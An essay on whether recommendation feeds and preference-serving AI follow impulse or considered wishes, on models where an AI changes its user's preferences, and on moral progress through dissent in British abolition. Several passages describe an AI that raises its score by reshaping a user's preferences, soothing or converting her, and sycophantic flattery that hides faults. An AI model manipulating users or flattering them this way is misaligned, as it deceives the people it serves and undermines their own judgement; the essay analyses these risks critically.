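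New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to users under 18 without a parent's consent, and Australia has banned under-16s from the major platforms. In 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law. In August, a judge declined to block California's law on addictive feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's view that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than the company's speech. That description fits only a user with a single set of interests. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the feed reflects what a user clicked on, which may be quite different from what she wanted.

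These decisions don't settle whether feeds generally serve impulse. A jury can find one company negligent towards one young woman without deciding anything about most adults, and a settlement without an admission of liability decides even less. Critics also dispute the evidence behind the verdicts. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) says that experts think the premise of addiction is mistaken, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as product defects.

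### Are considered wishes more real than clicks?

People may say they want piano lessons and serious news because they think they ought to. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives a reason to suspect this. Young adults in the study put together their own news feeds, which had even less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than a random selection did. They said they wanted politically diverse views, but the feeds they deliberately chose were no more diverse than the engagement-maximising one.

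The objection is weaker against the phone experiment, because people there set limits that actually stopped them and offered money to keep those limits. A person who only wanted to look disciplined could have set a limit too high to matter. So I would trust a stated wish more when somebody has given something up for it than when it is only an answer to a survey.

Clicks can also express a considered wish. In a laboratory experiment with a music player, reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who believed it relied on listening time. Nearly half of the participants said that they steer their feeds in everyday life, and some ignore posts they like so that they don't get too many similar ones. If Ruth skips a cake video for that reason, her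 click record partly reflects what she wants the system to show her in the future.

Engagement often reflects real value as well. In a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, described in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), customers benefited substantially more from personalised rankings than from a list of bestsellers. People can also overuse something that is good for them overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control on social media costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, but they cite estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value.

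On this evidence, feeds serve impulse over considered wishes only part of the time, and much more for some people than for others. People would rather have been doing something else for perhaps a third of the time they spend on social media.

### From a lost evening to a halt in development

None of these studies measured whether people's skills or character had stopped developing, and a wasted evening doesn't show that they had. Forty-eight minutes a day is about 290 hours a year, enough for Ruth to make a lot of progress on the piano, but she might spend that time watching television instead. When people in the phone experiment cut down, they reported better concentration and less distraction, but no clear change in happiness or life satisfaction. Many people also use the same platforms to learn things, including the piano.

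Feeds give a stronger reason to expect trouble from an AI that learns what people want in the same way. In the potato chip model, the effect of predicting clicks better depends on the content. If the content is like salad, the user benefits. But if the platform can lengthen her sessions only by making its content harder to stop consuming, better prediction brings it closer to the point where she gets nothing out of it. Session length doesn't show which is happening, so a more capable system that still judged only by engagement might make its content more compulsive while treating longer sessions as a sign that users were benefiting.

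A more capable AI could also look at better evidence. It could interview Ruth about her evenings, notice that she always regrets the third hour, and offer to hold back the videos. In the phone experiment, some people could extend a limit only after waiting between two and 20 minutes. Allcott and colleagues think even a short wait can help, because people are less tempted when deciding what to do a few minutes from now. An AI that made Ruth wait because she asked it to would be granting her wish. It is less certain that a company would sell such an AI, since a business that earns money from attention would lose some of it.

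If developers did build it, most of the failures in this evidence would disappear, because these are cases where machines gave people something other than what they wanted on reflection. The worry about comfortable stagnation would remain for people like the 42% who had no wish to change. An AI that read their wishes perfectly would leave their evenings as they were. (A feed may also change what its users want in the first place, which no interview about present wishes would reveal.)

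Leaving would probably be harder too. In the model, users quit once a platform does them more harm than good, and that threat limits how much it can harm them. But many people stay on social media because everyone they know is there, and some would prefer that the platform didn't exist. Someone who relied on one AI for work, shopping and companionship would have much more to lose by switching it off. The AI's flattery might also be harder to notice. GPT-4o's praise in April 2025 was so crude that people shared examples as jokes, but a better model would praise Ruth for the bars she had played well without mentioning her left hand.

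## What happens when people's preferences change, or the AI changes them?

The instruction to satisfy people's preferences is incomplete if those preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests, so somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later one counts.

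The case is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries may raise her satisfaction more than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified. An updating AI follows every change in what people want, including the changes it causes.

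### A model of an AI that can change its user

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the user wants and stays the same throughout.

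Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the user's state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state of mind comes with its own scores. An action can now change the world, the user or both. In symbols, a DR-MDP consists of:

- S, the possible states s of the world
- Θ, the user's possible states of mind θ
- A, the actions a open to the AI
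- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new state of mind θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the user would give this step if her state of mind were θ

To add up the scores over H steps, a designer has to say whose scores they are. Three obvious choices are:

- initial self: Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)
- self at the time: Σ R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)
- final self: Σ R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

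The best policy can depend on which of a person's preferences count, those he has now or those he has later. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates being shown one at −100, so by his current preferences the AI should leave him alone. But one showing turns him into a believer, who rates each further showing at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the AI is 100 points behind after the first step, even after the second and ahead after the third, so converting him is the best policy over three or more steps. If the final Bob's preferences are used to score every step, converting him is best even over a single step.

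Judging outcomes by Bob's initial preferences avoids this problem if the AI met him before he believed in conspiracies. If it met him afterwards, the best policy by that standard is to keep him a believer, and to win him back if he stops believing. This is value lock-in for one person, and asking him again every year might not prevent it, because a believer would ask for more of the same.

Following the initial self's wishes can also lead to a change that the person never enjoys. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

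A theorem generalises Bob's case under the rule that scores outcomes by the person's preferences at the time. It concerns a person with two possible states of mind, who moves from the first to the second only if the AI causes the change, and can never move back. If the AI can get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one, its best policy over a long enough period is to change her. This holds whether or not the change is good for her. An AI can therefore raise its score either by offering people something better or by making them easier to please.

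Shortening the period that the AI plans for removes some of this incentive, because the AI no longer gains from slow forms of influence. But it can also encourage clickbait, which gets a reaction immediately and loses the user's trust later. Only a system that plans ahead will account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

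The paper also compares these rules with real training methods. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the preferences a person has at each moment. RLHF is closer to following the person's final preferences, because raters judge an answer only after reading it, when any flattery has already influenced them. These comparisons are loose, and the theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a real system may never find.

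### A course, a feed and an opera

Suppose Ruth today rates an evening of her online piano course at 8 and an evening of her feed at 4. After a month of the feed, she would rate the feed at 9 and the course at 3. If she took the course instead, her ratings wouldn't change.

Her neighbour Daniel rates opera 2 and his usual playlists 5. If he spent a year studying opera, he would rate it 9, and the playlists would stay at 5. All these numbers are invented. Counting one rating per month, the totals for the first year are:

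| Who judges | Ruth: course | Ruth: feed | Daniel: playlists | Daniel: opera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | **96** | 48 | **60** | 24 |
| Self at the time | 96 | **103** | **60** | 24 |
| Final self | 96 | **108** | 60 | **108** |

An AI that follows people's current preferences protects Ruth from the feed, but it never introduces Daniel to opera. If it instead follows the preferences they end up with, it introduces Daniel to opera but also makes Ruth stop caring for the piano. Most people would want to block Ruth's change and allow Daniel's, but the ratings don't distinguish the two, since a low rating rises to 9 in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob. The same influence can seem welcome if we keep his numbers but change the story.

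Judging by the self at the time gives the worst result here, because it allows the feed but rules out opera. The feed needs only a month to change Ruth, and its total overtakes the course's in the sixth month. Opera takes a year to become rewarding, and its total doesn't overtake the playlists' until the twenty-second month. If acquiring a taste for something difficult generally takes longer than getting hooked, an AI that plans only a year ahead will favour things that hook people, even though it isn't biased against opera.

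A compromise would be to count the values of both selves. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should decide using a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. If the present self has weight w and the later self 1 − w, Ruth's feed scores 9 − 5w and her course 3 + 5w, so the course wins if w is above 0.6. For Daniel, opera scores 9 − 7w and the playlists 5, so opera wins if w is below about 0.57. No single weight gives both of them the result we wanted. A weight of 0.65 would work if Daniel rated his playlists 4, but only because the ratings happened to allow it.

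Weights also don't deal with the fact that the AI's choice determines which later Ruth will judge it. The later Ruth who loves the feed will exist only if the AI shows it to her. If it gives her the course instead, a different later Ruth will be glad of that.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. That protects Ruth if she would have stuck to the course on her own, but it allows Daniel opera only if he would have come to like it anyway. A stricter rule forbids the AI to alter the path of a person's preferences at all, and in most of their examples it leaves the AI nothing to do. Another uses a single set of preferences that somebody has decided is correct, such as what people would want if they were wiser.

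Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy π only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total score according to the person in state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. If Ruth would take the course and Daniel would play his playlists without the AI, Ruth's present self vetoes the feed and Daniel's vetoes the opera. Bob's present self vetoes the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be practical.

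Some of the difficulty arises because the scores record what a person thinks of an evening, but not what she thinks of becoming someone else. If Daniel would love to be a person who loves opera, his score of 2 doesn't show it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model and suggest letting people rate changes in their own preferences. Those ratings would distinguish Daniel's case from Ruth's if he wants to change and she doesn't, but they wouldn't help if Daniel has never thought about opera.

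### Does AI use already narrow what people think?

An AI could also entrench people's views unintentionally, by learning those views from them and repeating them back. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models and their users may form such a loop. The paper uses "lock-in" mainly for false beliefs that have become dominant and hard to change.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and tells the AI what she now believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, and each person treats the announcement as fresh evidence. But it already contains her own opinion, so she counts that twice. At the next step she reports a more confident belief, and the AI passes the extra confidence on to everybody. Whether the group recovers depends on this product:

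(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each of them, and λ₂ is how much each of them trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group converges on the truth if the product is below 1, but becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer if it is above 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when trust on each side is just over 0.1.

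That threshold seems alarmingly low, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, so the product needn't rise with the number of users. Fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from other sources also work against the loop. The model also assumes there is a true answer that people can get wrong, which isn't the case for a taste for opera. People might still mistake the AI's repetition of their own tastes for independent advice, though.

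Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views. On all four questions, opinions converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the question about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group started split into two camps, with an average near 0.5, and ended close to 0.9.

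It isn't clear why pooling opinions produced an extreme view instead of a middling one, but the language model may be the cause. All 100 simulated people were copies of one model, instructed to consult an authority and trust it to a set degree, and they never saw new evidence about the question. The simulation shows that the loop can occur when opinions are sentences instead of numbers, but it is poor evidence of how far real people would go along with it.

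The researchers looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured how widely the messages were spread across the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

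If the loop exists, the diversity of these value-laden concepts should fall over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend should also turn downwards when a new version arrives, because the new version has learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did so at all three version changes in the data.

The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the fall wasn't caused by a change in who was using the AI. Each version change was associated with a drop of 0.106 in the variety of topics a user raised. This figure is apparently in standard deviations, so the effect was small. All six measures of diversity fell, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

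Several links between these figures and the hypothesis are weak. A change of trend on the day of an update may not be due to the human data the new version learned from, because the new version also differs from the old one in many other ways. Users may have moved certain tasks from one model to another. The conversations took place on a separate site that used OpenAI's models, so the loop would have to run through ChatGPT users in general. Most importantly, a person who brings up fewer moral topics with a chatbot may hold the same views as before. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and want randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

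### Telling a change of mind from a bad day

People also change their answers when no AI is influencing them, as participants did in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. An AI that should follow real changes of mind has to tell them from slips, and the study gives some idea of how hard that is.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to see which facts about the patients mattered to them. They sorted people by how steady their answers were and how steady their models were. Of the 404 people, the 196 with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really cared about, and their choices look the same either way. An AI should stick to their earlier choices if they were getting tired, but go by the later ones if they were working out what they cared about.

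Another 153 people were unsteady on both counts. AI models trained on their choices had error rates between 5 and 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group. A model trained on one session usually predicted these people's choices less accurately the further ahead the choices were. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That seems right for decisions about kidneys, but reasons help less when the AI has influenced them, as with Bob the believer, who could explain at length why he changed his mind.

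### Rules for acceptable change

Since an AI that people use every day can hardly avoid influencing them, Kanwal and Tran propose to regulate the influence. Under their 2026 proposal, *Constructive Alignment*, an AI would try to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values for long.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she shouldn't wish that it had gone differently.
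- **Bounded influence:** it shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Ruth's feed could pass several of these. After a month she endorses it, because she now rates it 9. This could happen without the feed showing her anything false. The conflict between how she spends her evenings and her ambition to play would count against the feed at first, but would fade as her ambition did.

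A speed limit looks more promising. The feed raises its own rating by five points in a month, while opera gains seven in a year, so a limit of one point a month would stop the feed and allow the opera. But a slower feed would stay under the limit, and a single performance that changed Daniel's life would exceed it. The formula is also stricter than the description. It caps both the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline at every moment and the sum of those distances over time. A lasting change therefore adds to that sum every month, even if it came slowly and was good for the person.

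Much then depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that it could be minimal intervention for some systems, while for education it might be what a human tutor would do. If we compare the AI with a good opera teacher, Daniel's new taste is no deviation. But anyone who picks that baseline has already decided that learning to love opera is a good change.

Kanwal and Tran accept this. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test, so in practice it would often recommend only inaction. Once a model includes changes in preferences, they write, alignment is "underdetermined without further normative commitments" about which changes count as improvements. They add that non-intervention is the wrong baseline for someone whose preferences are already heading towards addiction or violence. Their five limits are meant to make these normative commitments explicit, but they leave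 others to set the size of each limit.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the Google DeepMind paper that supplied the earlier formula for lag, recommends assistants that adapt as their users change. Tomašev and colleagues prove that when circumstances drift steadily, any fixed pull by the assistant towards its record of the user's values makes the combined outcome for user and assistant worse, and a stronger pull makes it worse still.

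They also describe a "trust trap", because people in the model rely on an assistant according to how well it agrees with them, not how well it fits the world. In one simulation, an upheaval leaves everyone's values out of date. People whose assistants influence them weakly adapt quickly, while those under strong influence stay badly adapted but keep using their assistants heavily, since they and their assistants still agree. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides from the user how outdated the assistant's picture of her has become.

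This model contains a standard for good change. It assumes that at every moment there is an "optimal" set of values, the one expected to benefit people most in their circumstances, and that people do better the closer their values are to it. This standard measures how well people fit in, which may be reasonable for norms meant to help people cooperate, but a society can also reward people for fitting in with something terrible. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social processes is sometimes a moral necessity. In a society that profited from slavery and punished people who opposed it, an early abolitionist could score as badly adapted under this model, and an assistant that helped her adjust would appear to be doing her good.

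## Has moral progress depended on discontent and dissent?

If AI assistants had helped early abolitionists fit in, slavery might have lasted longer. That guess assumes that moral progress needs people who are unhappy with the rules and refuse to follow them. Some philosophers and social scientists think almost the opposite, that people widen their moral concern when they feel safe. If they are right, an AI that gave everyone what they wanted might speed up moral progress.

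### Why dissent might be necessary

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society needs people who disagree with it, including people who are wrong. An unpopular opinion may be true or partly true. And if nobody challenges a true opinion, people keep repeating it after they have forgotten the reasons for it. Mill extended this argument to ways of life in the third chapter, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, where he called for "experiments of living" so that people can find out in practice what each is worth.

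An AI that granted wishes could make such experiments easier. A group that wanted to share all its property could get land and houses just by asking. But people learn from an experiment only if it can fail. If the AI quietly covered the commune's losses, its members and neighbours would learn little about whether sharing property works.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives dissent a larger role, because she thinks that power distorts people's moral judgement and that argument alone seldom corrects it. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of Condorcet, an 18th-century French philosopher who supported rights for women and slaves. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades so that their owners didn't face ruin. John Newton, who wrote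 "Amazing Grace", had been a slave-ship captain, and his religion gave him no scruples about it. He looked back on the trade with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a blog post about one of Anderson's lectures.

Anderson's remedy is "contention", in which people who reject a rule complain about it and disrupt ordinary life until others can't ignore them. American slaveholders wrote many volumes claiming that slaves were content and better off than workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping north, while free workers didn't go south to become slaves.

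In economists' terms, the escapes revealed a preference. But an observer on a plantation would mostly have seen people doing as they were told. A system that inferred what people wanted from their behaviour, without accounting for the threat of whipping, would have concluded that they liked the work.

Philip Kitcher also starts from complaints in *Moral Progress* (2021), but his account involves less conflict. He thinks we make moral progress by solving problems in our present way of life, without needing a picture of a perfect one. People in charge sometimes ignore complaints, and people who are badly off sometimes don't complain because they have absorbed their society's view of them, which he calls false consciousness. He wants to make moral progress "more systematic and sure-footed", according to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral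 Progress*. He proposes a procedure in which everyone with a stake in a problem discusses it, and he thinks past changes could have come faster that way.

An AI that could listen to everybody at once might be very good at this. People in power have usually been free to ignore what they were told, but if they had to act on what the AI heard, it could even make the disruption Anderson describes unnecessary.

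### An AI in the age of abolition

The campaign against British slavery is a useful test because historians know a lot about who wanted what, and when. Suppose Britons in 1780 had a capable AI that served only free people.

Most of them wanted sugar and gave little thought to where it came from. By 1805, British colonies in the West Indies grew more than half of the world's sugar, using slave labour (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023, *Structural Transformation and Value Change*). If the AI had only 18th-century tools, it would probably have helped the planters run their estates more efficiently. If it could have made sugar by itself, the planters would have had much less use for slaves, and the slave trade might have shrunk. Slavery could then have ended on the sugar estates while most people still saw nothing wrong with owning a servant.

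In 1783, Parliament quickly dismissed a Quaker petition against the slave trade. An AI that went by majority opinion would have done the same. Four years later, 12 campaigners, nine of them Quakers, founded a national society against the trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, so events abroad helped a small group of dissenters get started.

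An AI that worked for each free person separately would have helped the Quakers write pamphlets against slavery and the planters write replies. Its effect on everyone else is harder to guess. In the late 1780s, abolitionists printed thousands of copies of a drawing that showed people packed in rows below the deck of the slave ship *Brookes*. Few readers had asked to see it. An AI that chose their reading to suit their existing tastes might have left the drawing out, although one that maximised engagement might have shown it to everybody.

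The campaign grew quickly. In Manchester, 11,000 people, about a fifth of the town's population, signed a petition in 1788. Many Britons gave up sugar grown by slaves. In 1792, the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade "gradually", and the House of Lords stalled even that. We might expect a similar compromise from an AI that balanced the wishes of campaigners, sugar buyers and planters, but it would seem moderate only to people who ignored the wishes of the slaves.

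HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how a conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted the abolition movement for a time. The movement recovered because activists in Britain persisted and enslaved people across the Atlantic resisted. An updating AI would have followed the public's interest in abolition as it faded and later returned. A fixed-target AI from 1780 would have continued to serve the slave trade, which is a clear case of value lock-in.

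Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 but left slavery in place. After Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work and demanded wages. The strike became a revolt, and the colonial authorities killed hundreds of them. By 1833, about one in five British men over 15 had signed petitions against slavery, and Parliament passed an act to abolish it. The government paid the owners £20 million, or 5% of Britain's GDP, and finished paying off the resulting debt only in 2015. The enslaved people got no compensation and had to keep working as "apprentices" until 1838.

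An updating AI that served free Britons might well have reached a settlement like the one of 1833, which gave the petitioners abolition and the slave owners money. But it would have done so only because other people had spent 50 years changing what Britons wanted. The cause Britons came to support was also expensive. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that the effort against slavery cost Britain 1.78% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867.

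Dissent also affected what came after slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States replaced slavery with free labour. She finds that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms than the principles of many white abolitionists would have given them. So even an AI that served those abolitionists would have aimed for less freedom than freed people won.

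### Whose preferences count?

Now suppose the AI had served everyone in 1780, including the slaves, who badly wanted to be free. If it only counted how many people wanted each outcome, several million sugar buyers could have outvoted them. But hardly anyone wants sweet tea as much as a person wants not to be a slave. An AI that took account of how much people wanted things would have freed the slaves at once, against their owners' wishes and without any Briton having to become a better person first.

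There was plenty of discontent with British slavery, but the people in power didn't count it, so slavery is a poor example of a wrong that survives because everybody is satisfied. An AI would have repeated that mistake if its builders had left out what slaves wanted, and in 1780 most builders probably would have. The Quakers and the rebels mattered because someone still had to change the builders' minds.

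Other people had preferences that nobody in power had to ask about. Most British men and virtually all women had no vote during these campaigns, and petitions gave them a way to be heard. Animals could not petition, but Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 because people objected on their behalf. This is evidence against reading Anderson's history to mean that the oppressed must always lead the resistance themselves. The Sentience Institute studies British antislavery for lessons to apply to the movement against animal farming, which the animals cannot lead.

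An AI that gives *people* what they want would take an animal's suffering into account only if some person minded it. If we are now making a serious moral mistake about a group whose interests nobody considers, such an AI would efficiently continue that mistake until somebody objected.

### When the wronged are content

An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit limited options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explains the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox's change of mind eases his frustration, but he neither chooses nor notices it, unlike a monk who deliberately trains himself to want less.

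The economist Amartya Sen gives an example from Singur, near Calcutta, where surveyors asked people about their health in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows were no healthier but had learned to expect so little that they didn't regard their condition as bad. They may also have been reluctant to complain to a surveyor.

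In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. Only men could move up to better-paid work there, but Jayamma didn't protest. An AI that served her wants might have given her lighter loads and a better house without opening the better-paid work to women. If all the women at the kiln felt as she did, there would have been no complaint for Kitcher's procedure to address. This is partly why he wants regular reviews of how a society lives, even when nobody is complaining.

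A silent person isn't necessarily content, though. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that people who seem to accept their deprivation are often making the best bargain available. Jayamma may have known that the rule was unfair and also that complaining could cost her the job. She might have told an AI what she wouldn't tell her foreman. But deciding that someone's contentment isn't real is also dangerous, because it gives others an excuse to overrule them.

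An AI that granted wishes might also undo some adaptive preferences as a side effect. The fox who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them may want them again once he can. Nussbaum describes village women who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Afterwards they pressed officials for better services. But an AI that waited for them to ask might not have helped them for a long time, because someone else had to raise the issue first.

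### Does security make people more moral?

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that comfort helps people adopt an inclusive morality, one that gives strangers, foreigners and, to some extent, animals a moral standing of their own. For most of human history, outsiders could bring violence or disease, and food was often short. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution therefore left people with a flexible moral psychology. Those who grow up among signs of danger tend to distrust outsiders, while those who grow up in safety can learn to care about them. They call inclusive morality a luxury good. In their view, safety isn't enough to produce it, but it declines without safety, and a politician can damage it just by persuading people that they are under threat.

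British abolition fits this account in one respect, because the movement stalled when the French Revolution frightened the propertied classes. The planters are harder to explain, because they were among the richest people in the empire and their wealth didn't make them inclusive. Buchanan and Powell could answer that planters lived in fear of revolt. That may be true, but almost every society has some threat that we could point to afterwards, so the theory is difficult to test on a single case.

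The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel have much more data. Around 1970, Inglehart asked people in six West European countries to choose between goals such as keeping order or fighting rising prices and goals such as protecting free speech or having more say in decisions. People who put order and prices first outnumbered those who put speech and participation first by about four to one. The ratio was more than ten to one among the oldest, but the two groups were about equal among those who grew up in postwar prosperity. The young didn't adopt their grandparents' priorities as they aged, so the balance shifted as older people died, and by the mid-2000s the two groups were roughly the same size.

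Later work used the World Values Survey, which has covered more than 100 countries since 1981. Welzel's *Freedom Rising* (2013) combines 12 of its questions, on topics such as women's equality, divorce, homosexuality and free speech, into an index of "emancipative values". People in richer countries score higher on average, and younger people score higher than older ones in nearly every part of the world.

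These patterns don't prove that security changes people's values. Changes in values could instead lead to security. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson used the ages of people in the same surveys to reconstruct earlier values, and found that countries tended to become more secular before they became richer (*Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, 2018). Figueroa and Fouka also cite historians who think new ideas helped start Britain's industrial growth. Richer countries also have more schooling, bigger cities and more mass media, any of which could change people's views.

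New generations replacing older ones can't explain every change either. Figueroa and Fouka report that the share of Americans who approved of same-sex relationships rose from 20% in 1990 to 60% in 2020. Suppose half of the adults in 2020 had come of age or moved to the country since 1990, and nobody in the other half had changed their mind. That other half would contribute 10 percentage points, so every newcomer would have had to approve for the total to reach 60%. Many older people must have changed their minds, at a time when gay Americans were campaigning and coming out to their families.

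Figueroa and Fouka, who studied the movement to abolish slavery in Britain, suggest that growing wealth can change a society without changing anyone's values, by giving more power to people who already hold different ones. They examined about 12,000 petitions and found that places where industry was growing sent more of them. Manufacturers were the largest group of signatories on a surviving Manchester petition from 1806, and they tended to sign earlier than others. Manufacturers in Parliament were also more likely to vote against slavery, and they often used the language of fairness and harm, even in speeches on other subjects. They had little to lose from abolition, since only one of them had links to slave ownership, compared with about 30% of MPs with merchant interests.

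That last finding is a reason for optimism about an AI that meets people's wants. The slaveholders Anderson describes deceived themselves because they lived off slavery. If nobody's comfort depended on another person's labour, fewer people would have a reason to defend exploiting it. People might still want to feel superior to somebody, though, and having more goods would not change that.

Security also doesn't seem to make people docile. The Europeans who put free speech and participation first were more likely than others to sign petitions and join demonstrations. They had enough to eat and used their freedom from worry to criticize the authorities. If people who never had to work for their security behave the same way, dissent could increase as life becomes more comfortable.

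### What people could refuse to give

Dissenters have often won because rulers needed something from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments and economies have served people's interests largely because they depended on people's work, taxes, military service and willingness to obey. A state that needed educated workers built schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even an autocrat has needed most of his subjects to cooperate. If AI did the work and the fighting, and taxes on AI companies paid for the government, people could still strike or refuse to serve, but this would put little pressure on the government.

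The strikers in Jamaica could hurt the planters because the planters needed them to harvest the cane. If machines had harvested it, a strike would have harmed the planters little, but the machines would also have removed most of the reason for owning slaves. The danger is greatest where powerful people no longer need a group's labour but still have some other reason to treat it badly, such as wanting its land.

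The British vote on slavery gives some support to the idea that unrest matters. Figueroa and Fouka found that MPs were more likely to vote against slavery when there was labour unrest, perhaps because a popular cause distracted people from grievances at home. Stronger support for abolition in an MP's own constituency made no such difference. This suggests that MPs responded more to disorder than to their constituents' moral opinions, although those opinions may have influenced them in ways that constituency figures don't show.

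Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual accounts like this one treat people as onlookers. He expects organised resistance, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising, and that screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. But he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His examples mostly involve people who have lost work or fear losing it. An AI that gave them everything they wanted might leave too few angry people to start a movement, and the few who did object would have little to bargain with.

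### Was suffering necessary, or only disagreement?

Slaves wanted to be free in ancient Rome too, and sometimes rebelled. Yet 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Brown, says no lasting or successful moral campaign against slavery existed anywhere before the British movement of the 1700s. Slaves had been miserable for thousands of years, so their misery alone can't explain why abolition came when it did. In 1700s Britain, for the first time, a large number of people objected to slavery although it did them no harm, and had the money and freedom to organise.

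This happened only once, so we can't tell which of its causes were necessary. Brown thinks it might not have happened at all. But I don't see anything in this history that justifies keeping people miserable for the sake of moral progress. The suffering of slaves was both the abolitionists' evidence and the wrong they were trying to end. If an AI had prevented that suffering, nobody would have needed to make progress on slavery.

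Disagreement is much harder to do without, because comfortable people can be wrong about people they never think about. Fortunately, an AI can't end disagreement just by supplying goods. A gay American in 1990 might have had a good job and a nice house and still wanted his neighbours to stop thinking his relationship was wrong. Goods couldn't satisfy that wish, or the Quakers' wish to end slavery, because both were demands on other people.

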